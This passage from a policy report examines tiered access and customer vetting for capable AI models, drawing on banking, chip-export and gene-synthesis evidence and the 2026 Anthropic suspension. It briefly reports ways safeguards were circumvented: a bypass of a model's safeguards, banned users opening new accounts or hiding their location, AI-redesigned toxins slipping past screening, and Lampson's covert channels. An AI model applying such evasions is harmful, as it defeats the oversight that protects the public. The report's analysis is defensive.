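- **The provider screens outputs.** Software compares generated sequences with known pathogens. If a match does not fit the user's declared purpose, the provider can freeze the output until a person has reviewed it.
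- **The provider watches for patterns over time.** Repeated matches or unusual use lead to a review, and a human decides whether to suspend access.

An influenza vaccine researcher who generates a sequence resembling a viral protein would pass the review, but a user who had declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes (the genes in a cell's energy-producing parts) would face more questions about the same sequence.

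Feldman and colleagues would refuse access to anyone who is on a US government sanctions, terrorism or export-control list, or who has been convicted under biological weapons laws. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool could lose access for all its staff. Providers would also share lists of banned users so that those users could not move to a competitor.

This gives institutions a reason to check carefully, and a university knows its own researchers better than an AI company does. But the provider then has to judge institutions worldwide, and the government lists named in the proposal are American. The second tier is also a guardrail, since it examines content. Feldman and colleagues describe verification without monitoring as inadequate, so their proposal is an argument for putting access control first, not for using it alone.

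In cybersecurity, the corresponding proposal is differential access, which aims to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Providers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to medium-risk ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few selected defenders. They would choose those defenders by how securely an organization can handle the model and how much other people depend on that organization. These criteria can conflict, since many people may depend on a small water company with weak security.

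A government or developer could help such a company without giving it access to the model, by using the model to run simulated attacks on the company's systems and handing over the results. Other options include approval that ends when a specific task is complete, secure terminals in controlled buildings, and a narrower version of the model useful only for certain defensive work. Each option reduces the number of people the provider has to trust or limits what they can do if they betray that trust.

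In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that an independent body, rather than developers, set the access tiers. It would rate each AI system by its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating on any of these would determine the tier. Only vetted organizations could use the most capable systems, and every use would be traceable to somebody accountable. Like the other proposals, this one exists only on paper and has no measured rates of false acceptance or false refusal.

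### The programmes in operation

OpenAI and Anthropic have put parts of these designs into practice. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is based on the principle that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, in proportion to "trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). The April announcement named 17 participating organizations, including Bank of America, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for using its models, with the first grants going to four security firms. It gave government testing institutes in the US and UK access to GPT‑5.4‑Cyber so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

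At first, Anthropic itself chose the participants in Project Glasswing. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. It also reported that by June Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments but was still working on a formal programme to decide who would get Mythos 5 and later models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has since published criteria and three tiers for its Cyber Verification Program.

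The rules of the two companies' programmes correspond closely to the classical designs.

| Design | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Verified attributes | Approval of the organization for a specific model, with stronger verification for more permissive models | Photo ID for individuals; legal name, address and registration number for organizations |
| Roles | A lower and an upper tier of vetted customers | Three tiers, with US government involvement in reviews for the highest |
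| Least privilege | For the strongest cyber model, access only through a chosen project, its key and listed network addresses | Removal of safeguards only for the work that the tier covers |
| Limits on passing access on | Ban on resale and on relaying other people's requests | Assessment of who ultimately benefits from the access |
| Monitoring | More monitoring for more powerful capabilities | Retention of enrolled customers' data by default, to detect misuse |

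These programmes show that providers can apply the designs to AI models, but their early members were easy to vet. OpenAI's 17 named participants are mostly large American companies, and eight of them are banks or asset managers. A provider can confirm the identity of a company like Bank of America without a new identity system. With 200 participants, it can also assign an employee to investigate each one. An unknown security consultancy in a country with a poor company register is harder to identify, and a provider could not investigate each applicant this way if thousands of such firms applied at once.

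### Correct decisions from false information

A provider can enforce access decisions quickly for a very large number of customers in many countries, if the information behind those decisions is correct. Google's record is better evidence of this than any AI company's, because it covers years of operation on a far larger scale.

Google has an advantage over model providers because its users are the authority on who should see what they share. When Alice shares a photo with Bob, Zanzibar only has to carry out her decision. A model provider has to record facts about strangers: that an employer is genuine, that a company is based where it claims to be, and that its staff will use the model for the purpose they gave.

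Better enforcement does not correct mistakes in the facts that an access rule relies on. Suppose that the software wrongly allows one unauthorized request in 100,000, and that vetting wrongly approves one hostile applicant in 100. Making the software ten times more accurate would not stop the approved attacker, because that attacker's requests all satisfy the rule and the server correctly allows them.

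## How customer vetting has performed in banking, chip exports and gene synthesis

Banks, chip exporters and companies that make DNA to order have had to vet unfamiliar customers in other countries for years. Banking has the longest record. It also has the best evidence, because researchers have posed as customers and counted how often anyone checked their identity.

### Banks and the firms that sell companies

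When a company opens an account, a US bank takes four main steps.

1. It verifies the identity of the people behind the company, for example from a passport.
2. It identifies the beneficial owners, meaning the people who really own or control the company.
3. It compares their names with government sanctions lists.
4. It learns what the customer's normal business looks like and monitors the account for suspicious payments.

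The second step can miss a company's owners. According to The National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026), a bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person who runs it. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it may take the customer's word that they are the owners unless it has reason to doubt this. If five partners each own 20%, the bank has to identify only the person who runs the company.

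US banks have worked under this rule since 2018. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) describes changes the Treasury proposed in November 2026. Banks could get ownership information from third parties, as long as the customer certifies it. The Treasury would also make permanent a concession from February that lets banks skip repeating the check each time an existing customer opens another account. This concession saves work but makes banks rely more on monitoring to notice when a customer has new owners.

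The best test of such checks concerns the firms that set up companies for other people. Most shell companies, which have no real business, are legal, but one that nobody can trace to its owner is very useful for laundering money or evading sanctions. More than 180 countries have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body for fighting money laundering. Those standards require that authorities can find a company's real owners, which in practice depends on incorporation firms collecting proof of identity.

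For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. In each email, the consultant asked to set up a company and asked which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's profile and the rest of the message. Some consultants came from low-risk countries, while others had profiles that suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and others offered to pay extra if the firm ignored them.

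Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for no identity document at all. The rest of the 48% asked for a copy but did not require anyone to certify it. Mentioning the rules or the penalties for breaking them made no difference. Offering extra money made firms less likely to demand certified documents. Firms were less likely to reply to a possible terrorist, but one that did reply offered anonymity for an extra $25.

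Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared these results with a second round a decade later.

| Response, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

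The small decline may not be real, because the second sample came from a more thorough search and some firms had left the industry in the meantime. But there is no sign of improvement, even though governments had tightened the rules. The main reform of the decade was the public register of beneficial owners, but entries did not require proof, and the British register included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

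The experiments recorded offers rather than completed sales, so some firms may have asked for a passport later. But a firm that asked for a passport scan counted as at least partly compliant, and nobody tested whether it would have spotted a forgery.

Even with a failure rate of 8.7%, a criminal can probably get an offer without identification by writing to enough firms. If the firms decide independently, a criminal who writes to 10 of them has a 60% chance of at least one such offer, and one who writes to 25 has a 90% chance. People who want a restricted AI model can't shop around while only one or two companies sell anything comparable, but they could if the provider sold access through dozens of cloud platforms and security vendors that each did their own vetting.

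### Where the checks were weakest

Untraceable companies were much harder to buy in offshore financial centres than in rich countries, the opposite of what most people would expect. In the first round, a customer had to approach an average of more than 25 firms in offshore centres to find one that would sell such a company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. In the United States, most firms ignored the emails. Of the 660 that replied, 324 refused, 62 asked for identification and 274 asked for none. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, also found OECD firms less compliant than those elsewhere, though both studies come from the same research team.

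This supports the premise that some countries check much less carefully than others. It also suggests that a provider would be wrong to scrutinize applicants from poor countries and tax havens while approving companies registered in Delaware with little checking.

Findley and colleagues also found that, in several countries that regulated incorporation firms, the firms had near-perfect records of asking for identification. This supports the case for access control, because ordinary businesses can evidently collect documents from strangers when a regulator makes them.

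Findley and colleagues compared each country's regulations in 2010 with how its firms behaved and found that the laws accounted for about 17% of the variation in compliance. They describe this as a relatively strong relationship, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The United States had much better rules on paper than in practice.

Banks face stricter supervision than incorporation firms, but they also performed poorly. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies looked like corruption, terrorism or tax risks, and others looked innocuous. The banks treated the two kinds almost identically, although international rules tell them to examine risky customers more closely. They were just as indifferent to how much money the customer offered.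 Findley and colleagues think bank staff are more likely to be following a routine whoever the customer is than acting out of greed, which is what ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) implied when it described the industry as turning a blind eye. An AI company that processes thousands of applications with a standard form could easily develop the same habit.

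Estimates suggest that the system as a whole stops very little dirty money. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze probably around 0.2% of laundered money. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated in 2020 that the controls cost more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals.

Neither estimate measures vetting well. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so the denominator is a guess. Seizures depend on police and courts as well as banks, and the statistics omit money that criminals never tried to deposit because they expected the bank to check them. Figures for compliance costs come largely from surveys of the firms that pay them. The estimates are good evidence that a great deal of criminal money gets through, but an AI provider cannot use them to work out what share of hostile applicants its own checks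 would miss.

### Chip exports and rented computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company could get around the restrictions by smuggling the chips in or by renting the computing power of chips in another country over the internet. The original controls did not cover renting.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed dealing with chip rentals by requiring cloud companies to vet their largest customers. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing, and can convert them into a total number of calculations. Customers above a threshold would have to prove their identity. The cloud company would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and the government could order it to refuse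 some of them.

Egan and Heim argued that vetting cloud customers would be more precise than controlling chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers because they expected it to push China towards building its own alternatives. They also treated banking as a mature model to learn from. The shell-company experiments suggest that banking's rules are mature but many firms don't follow them.

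A US rule of January 2026 required companies in China that imported certain advanced chips to vet their own customers and keep prohibited ones from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The US was therefore relying on companies in China to turn away users with links to foreign militaries, possibly including China's own. Those companies would find it hard to resist pressure from the Chinese government.

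Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent was in China, wherever the buyer was based. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance in May 2026 clarifying that this rule still applied. BIS (2026) added that legitimate data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

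The best-known case of suspected chip diversion concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a former executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are allegations, and Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

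Such a case can move slowly. In The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department says it opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Investigators inspected the company in person, and the Justice Department took over a criminal inquiry that was still open in November 2026. Singapore and Malaysia were also investigating whether buyers had sent servers on from Malaysia to other countries. If the suspicions are correct, Nvidia could stop further sales but could not disable what it had already delivered.

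In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to their part in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Such cases prove that people get past the checks, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because investigators count only the schemes they discover.

### The rule of November 2026

A US rule that directly covers rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets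 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates the threshold to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, at roughly 16,000 TPP each.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must look at where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and must also count access through intermediaries. The location of the data centre and the customer's address make no difference. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer in an unrestricted country that trains models for a company in a restricted one.

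Suppose a Singapore company with a parent in Shanghai wants to rent 800 chips from a Malaysian operator, 400 at each of two sites.

1. The exporter asks the operator who its customers are and who owns them.
2. The operator traces the Singapore company to its parent in Shanghai.
3. The exporter adds up the capacity. If the two sites share work over a network, they count as one, and 800 × 16,000 is 12.8 million, which is above the threshold.
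4. The exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides the case individually.

If the operator cannot or will not answer in the first step, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. If it ships without doing so, Katten explains, the government presumes that it knew of a prohibited use, so exporters gain nothing by not asking. A bank, by contrast, can accept a customer's account of who owns it if nothing looks suspicious.

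The rule also applies after delivery. If the Shanghai company's subsidiary becomes a customer a year later, the operator needs authorization for chips already running. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold got 90 days to obtain a licence.

The threshold leaves gaps. If the two sites have no connection, each provides 6.4 million TPP and the new control does not apply, although an older one might if the restricted company bought the chips or is their main user. The threshold also measures capacity rather than total use, unlike the one Egan and Heim proposed. A customer with 700 chips for a year stays below it, while one with 800 chips for a day exceeds it, even though the first does more than 300 times as much computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recommends that companies send BIS comments on the threshold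 and the method of adding up sites.

The rule is too new to show whether tracing ultimate parents works, but it does show that a government now considers such tracing necessary. The exporter relies on the data centre's checks, and the data centre relies on what its customers disclose. OpenAI's plan to reach small customers through security vendors would create a similar chain of reliance.

### Gene synthesis

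Laboratories buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders use software to compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and their staff check that the customer is a real institution with a legitimate reason to want the DNA. If the software finds a match, they examine the customer more closely. Wybitul proposes a similar combination of content checks and customer vetting for AI models.

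Much of the screening in gene synthesis has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which include many of the largest manufacturers, have followed a common protocol since 2009, but manufacturers don't have to join. Under a 2024 US framework, researchers with federal funding were supposed to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, an executive order directed officials to revise or replace that framework. British guidance from 2024 was also voluntary.

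In 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how gene synthesis companies screen orders. They placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 companies, on behalf of an organization that did no laboratory work, and 36 of the companies sent the DNA. Selling the fragments was legal. But a customer without a laboratory should have prompted questions, and the test suggests that vetting added little once the software had failed to flag the orders. The testers were specialists who knew far more about screening than most criminals would.

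A test of the screening software alone gave a more mixed result. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers ran the test entirely on computers and did not make the toxins. The remaining 3% helps explain why Feldman and colleagues want providers of biological AI tools to start by vetting the customer, though the influenza test shows that customer checks can fail just as badly.

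### How a hosted model differs

An AI provider can do some things that these suppliers cannot, so their failure rates do not carry over directly.

| Supplier | Can it revoke access? | What can it see? | What can one wrongly admitted customer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes, but money already sent is usually gone | Payments, but not always their purpose | Launder a small part of the total |
| Chip exporter | No, it can only stop future sales | Nothing, unless the buyer reports it | Little with a few chips, much more with thousands |
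| DNA manufacturer | No, it can only refuse future orders | The sequence, but not the work in the laboratory | Usually little, but possibly start an epidemic |
| Provider of a hosted model | Yes, but the customer keeps earlier answers | Every request and answer, if it reads them | Obtain an attack that works against many targets |

Providers can revoke access to a hosted model, so vetting its customers can be somewhat less accurate than vetting chip buyers and still be as useful, provided someone discovers a mistake before the customer gets what it wanted. The Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, and Nvidia could still sell to the company until June 2025, whereas an attacker with a capable cyber model might need only a few hours.

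Whether a supplier discovers a vetting mistake depends on what it can see. An AI provider could do better than banks, chip exporters and gene synthesis companies because it could read both the request for an exploit and the exploit itself, while a bank sees only that one company paid another. Without any content checks, though, the provider would know less than a bank, which at least sees who receives the money. The provider's better visibility therefore helps only when vetting is combined with guardrails.

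A single vetting error can often do more harm with AI models than in banking or chip exports. Banking can tolerate some errors because the harm adds up gradually. If a bank turns away 99 of 100 similar launderers, it keeps out about 99% of their money. Computing power adds up in much the same way, so the US rule can ignore customers with fewer than about 750 chips. But an exploit can be copied. If a provider turns away 99 of 100 attackers and the last one obtains an exploit and sells it to the rest, the vetting has only delayed the other 99.

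## Can a provider tell who its customers are?

A provider that vets a customer may need to establish who the customer is, which country they are a citizen of, who owns the organization they work for, and what they want the model for. Checking one of these often reveals nothing about the others.

| Fact | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID and a live selfie; for a business, its name, address and registration number | Whether the same person goes on using the account |
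| Nationality | Passport, some identity cards, residence permit | Whether the person has a second nationality |
| Ownership | Company registers and the customer's own statement | Owners who hide behind other people or companies |
| Purpose | The customer's statement, past work, licences and contracts | What the customer will do after approval |

### Identity and nationality

Identity is the easiest of the four to check. An outside company, Persona, collects the photo IDs and selfies that Anthropic asks for. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, but not photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs. The selfie makes a stolen document harder to use, because the thief's face has to match the photo.

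A provider can confirm someone's identity this way without learning their nationality. A passport states nationality, but a driving licence usually doesn't, and foreigners can get a licence in the country where they live. Germany issues its national identity card only to citizens, while India's Aadhaar card is open to foreign residents and does not prove citizenship. The United States and Britain have no national identity card. A provider that needed to know every customer's nationality would therefore have to require passports in many countries, and would lose honest customers who have never needed one.

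Even a passport shows only one nationality. Someone with Russian and Israeli citizenship can upload the Israeli passport, and the provider has no international register to check for other citizenships.

Providers restrict customers by location more often than by nationality. They can estimate location from a network address or a payment card, but it is a poor substitute for nationality because people travel and emigrate. Users can also easily disguise their location with a VPN, a service that makes them appear to be connecting from another country.

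### Ownership and purpose

Companies from China and other restricted countries were still using Anthropic's models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic therefore extended its ban to organizations that companies from those countries control, including any they own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025).

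Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Berlin. The Shanghai company controls the holding company, which controls the Berlin firm. Anthropic's rule refers to control, so the Berlin firm is probably ineligible, even though the Shanghai company's indirect stake is only 36% (60% of 60%), which is below the limit. Anthropic would not discover this if it checked only the Berlin firm's direct owner, which is Singaporean.

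The announcement does not explain how Anthropic traces a company's owners. Anthropic asks for a registration number as part of its business check, but the number is only as useful as the information in the register. Delaware's public records, for example, do not list a company's owners, so a provider would have to ask the company who owns it.

Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's rules also exclude employees of companies registered in unsupported countries, even those who work elsewhere. Passports and driving licences do not name the holder's employer. If an employee of a Moscow company opens a personal account in Berlin, Anthropic has to infer the employer from other evidence, such as an email address, or rely on the employee to admit it.

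A customer's purpose is the hardest fact to check because it concerns the future. OpenAI may ask a business about its activities and intended use, and compare its documents with registration or tax records. These records can confirm that a security firm has existed for ten years, but they don't show what its staff will ask the model to do.

A provider can verify a narrow purpose more easily than a broad one. If a tester applies to examine one bank's website during the first two weeks of November, the provider can ask the bank whether it hired the tester. The provider has no one to ask when the stated purpose is "security research".

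Ownership rules partly make up for this weakness. A customer can describe its purpose honestly and still end up serving another one. Anthropic argues that governments such as China's can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

### The suspension of June 2026

A US government order tested Anthropic's ability to identify its customers three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026 and required the company to suspend both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

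Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The department used its export-control powers after the government learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier AI model on national security grounds.

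CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had known who they were, but the order took effect immediately and the company could not check nationality in time, so it disabled both models for all customers late that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

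On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic describes its work on safeguards during those weeks but does not mention a nationality check. Access returned because the government withdrew the restriction, so the episode does not show whether Anthropic could have enforced it with more time.

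### Could Anthropic have complied with more time?

Anthropic would have faced some of the obstacles however long it had to prepare. Greenberg Traurig explains that the problem isn't limited to people who sign in to Claude directly, because companies also build the models into internal tools, products and automated agents.

1. A student in Ohio signs in to Claude with her own account. Anthropic can ask her for a passport.
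2. An engineer at a Chicago bank uses an internal tool that sends requests with the bank's key. Anthropic sees the key and may not know the engineer's name. The bank knows who he is and can check his nationality.
3. A designer in Toronto uses an app from a small software company, which sends her requests to Claude with its own key. Anthropic doesn't know she exists, and the software company may know only her email address.

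Anthropic could require each software company to check all its users' passports, but it would then rely on thousands of small companies to do this honestly and well.

The order also left no room for error. If a provider had 7 million users who were foreign nationals and a passport check wrongly passed 1% of them, the provider would still be serving 70,000 people the government had told it to exclude. A provider might accept that error rate if it were trying to reduce the number of attackers, but might not risk it under an order covering "any foreign national."

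There is also good evidence that Anthropic failed largely because it was unprepared. It had only hours to act, on a Friday evening. It had begun collecting passports and other IDs through Persona in April, but only for a few purposes, so most customers had probably never shown it any ID, and those who had might have used a driving licence.

Businesses with more time do enforce rules based on nationality. US companies that handle export-controlled technology must consider which employees are foreign nationals, because sharing the technology with one can count as an export even inside the United States. These companies know their employees personally and already hold their documents.

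The payments company Revolut has applied such a rule. In November 2025, it told Russian clients living in Europe on long-term visas that it had frozen their accounts, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. New EU sanctions banned payment services for Russians and Belarusians unless they had citizenship of, or a residence permit from, an EU country, another member of the European Economic Area, or Switzerland. Revolut could evidently identify many of the customers affected, though this does not show how many it missed. The rule also cut off people who were living in Europe legally but had a visa instead of a residence permit.

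The June suspension is therefore strong evidence that a provider cannot introduce nationality checks in an evening, but weak evidence that it never could. Checking people who sign in directly would mostly take money and time. OpenAI had about 800 million users in April 2025, by its chief executive's estimate (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). At $2 each, the lowest price on the list that Wybitul cites, checking all of them once would cost about $1.6 billion. Business customers could check their own staff.

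When people use the model through another company's product, the provider could exclude foreign nationals only by trusting that company's checks or by no longer selling to companies that build such products. The partial restoration of 26 June avoided this problem by restoring the model to a limited group of approved organizations, so Anthropic did not have to establish the nationality of millions of individual users.

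### The identity checks that providers now use

Both OpenAI and Anthropic had identity checks before the order. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organization verification, which gives software developers access to advanced models and other features. Anthropic followed a year later and was the first major AI chatbot company to ask for government ID and selfies, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026).

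Anthropic's new privacy policy, effective 8 July 2026, allows the company to request a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a set of measurements of the user's face, called a facial geometry template (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). A spokesperson said this would apply to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. Anthropic has also added checks on businesses. These measures help establish who a customer is, but neither is a general check of nationality.

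The current version of OpenAI's scheme is stricter in some respects. Under *API Organization Verification*, each person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block anyone who tries to verify more. An attacker who wants 100 verified accounts therefore needs 100 people's documents.

OpenAI accepts identity documents only from the countries and territories it supports, and its published list includes Afghanistan as well as wealthy countries such as Austria. An attacker who can get genuine documents from an official in any supported country does not need to forge documents from a country with better safeguards.

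Several groups of honest people may be unable to pass these checks:

- people whose only ID is digital, expired, damaged or on temporary paper
- people whose documents come from a country that OpenAI does not support, although a residence permit from a supported country may help those who have emigrated
- informal groups, such as volunteers who maintain a piece of free software together, that have no business registration number
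- people who refuse to give a company their passport and a scan of their face

Neither company's help page gives the share of applicants who fail. The evidence on false refusals is mostly individual complaints. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer describes being rejected after the verification process appeared to succeed, with no chance to try again. The reason is unclear from the post, and the developer might have been ineligible.

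OpenAI does not let staff override a verification result and does not explain individual decisions. This protects it against applicants who try to persuade staff to approve them, but also means some mistakes will not be corrected. Customers it rejects keep the access they already had. Anthropic allows several attempts and invites customers who still can't pass to contact it. People whose accounts it has banned can also appeal.

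### Reports from holders of Russian passports

In October 2026, people with Russian passports reported that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they verified their identity. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a paying customer living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Other users reported similar bans in Georgia and Armenia.

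Anthropic's published rules do not exclude people because of their citizenship. If it banned these users because of their passports, it was either applying an unpublished rule or treating the passports as evidence that they were in Russia. In the second case, the ban on the customer in New Zealand would be a false refusal under Anthropic's rules.

But the reports do not show that nationality was the cause. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence for it. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* mentions users who passed with Russian driving licences, and Meduza found that some people with Chinese passports also passed. Anthropic may have asked many of these users for ID because it already suspected them of something else. People who passed had little reason to post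 about it, so nobody can calculate a ban rate from the complaints.

In *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026), from the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, Yuri Brisov of the firm Digital & Analogue Partners gives another explanation. He thinks Anthropic is acting against disguised locations and irregular payments in general. Claude is not officially available in Russia, so users there have to disguise their location, and many pay through intermediaries. This would explain bans inside Russia better than the one in New Zealand.

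A check that covers only some accounts can be easy to avoid. In the same article, Roman Dushkin, the founder of a Russian company, said that one of his employees lost access, registered a new account and carried on working. Dushkin kept his own access and had not given Anthropic any documents.

Customers can also move to a provider that checks less. The Information interviewed a co-founder of a Beijing startup who lost access to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, shortly after Anthropic announced an ID policy. He did not know whether the policy had caused his ban. He switched to OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, which did not require ID, although OpenAI also prohibited customers in China.

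### Ten million applicants or a few hundred

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when hostile applicants are rare. Suppose 10 million people apply for access and 100 are hostile. A check that flags 99% of the hostile applicants and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 99 hostile applicants and about 100,000 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
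| Hostile applicants | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Honest applicants | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,098 | 9,899,902 | 10,000,000 |

The check catches 99 of the 100 attackers, but only about one in 1,000 applicants it flags is an attacker. To raise that share to half, the check would have to flag only about one in 100,000 honest applicants.

The provider could have employees review the customers it flags instead of refusing them all. At half an hour per case, this would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 28 people, which a large AI company could afford. Reviewers' mistakes are a harder problem. If they wrongly rejected 1% of the honest applicants and wrongly approved 10% of the hostile ones, the provider would turn away about 1,000 honest people and admit about 11 attackers, including the one the original check missed. Compared with refusing everyone flagged, review would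 greatly reduce the harm to honest customers but let in about ten more attackers.

What happens to rejected applicants matters as much as how many there are. Banning 100,000 honest people from all of the provider's models would do them serious harm. If they can still use the public model and lose only the chance to use a more permissive one, most will hardly notice. But the public model must then be safe to offer to everyone who failed the check, including the 99 attackers, so a highly capable one needs guardrails.

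A provider that admits only a few hundred organizations can review applicants individually. With 300 applicants, the same check would wrongly flag about three honest ones, and an employee could call them. The provider could also spend 40 hours investigating every applicant, including those that raised no suspicion. That would take 12,000 hours, or about seven people working for a year. Investigating 10 million applicants as thoroughly in a year would take more than 200,000 people.

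Inviting organizations, rather than waiting for applications, also makes it harder for attackers to put themselves forward. In June, more than 100 US companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5, a list of roughly this size.

The error rates of such a list of approved organizations can look better than they are, because an organization that never had a chance to apply does not count as a false refusal, even if it needs the model to defend a hospital or a water supply. Investigating an organization for 40 hours also does not vet everyone who works there. If 300 approved organizations each give the model to 50 employees, the provider has 15,000 users it did not choose itself.

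## Does access stay with the customers who were approved?

Once a provider has approved an organization, other people decide who uses the model. Strangers can get in with stolen, shared or resold keys. A contractor may need the same access as employees and may hire its own subcontractors. Even a user who follows every rule about keys and accounts can send the model's answers to someone else.

Selling through cloud platforms adds another weak point. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that its customer verification varies by access channel, and that this may limit its ability to keep malicious actors out.

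### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson, who developed the access matrix, also pointed out that rules about who may read data do not control what the reader does with it. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. If the program calculates taxes, for example, the computer can stop it from opening the customer's other files, but the program has to read the tax data to do its job and might then send that data to its owner.

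Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A program could save the data in a file that its owner can open, or encode it in the bill. It could also vary its speed in a pattern that another program detects from the load on the computer. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which nobody designed for communication, covert channels. Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but he considered that rule impractical. He also observed that the victim usually gets no sign of a leak.

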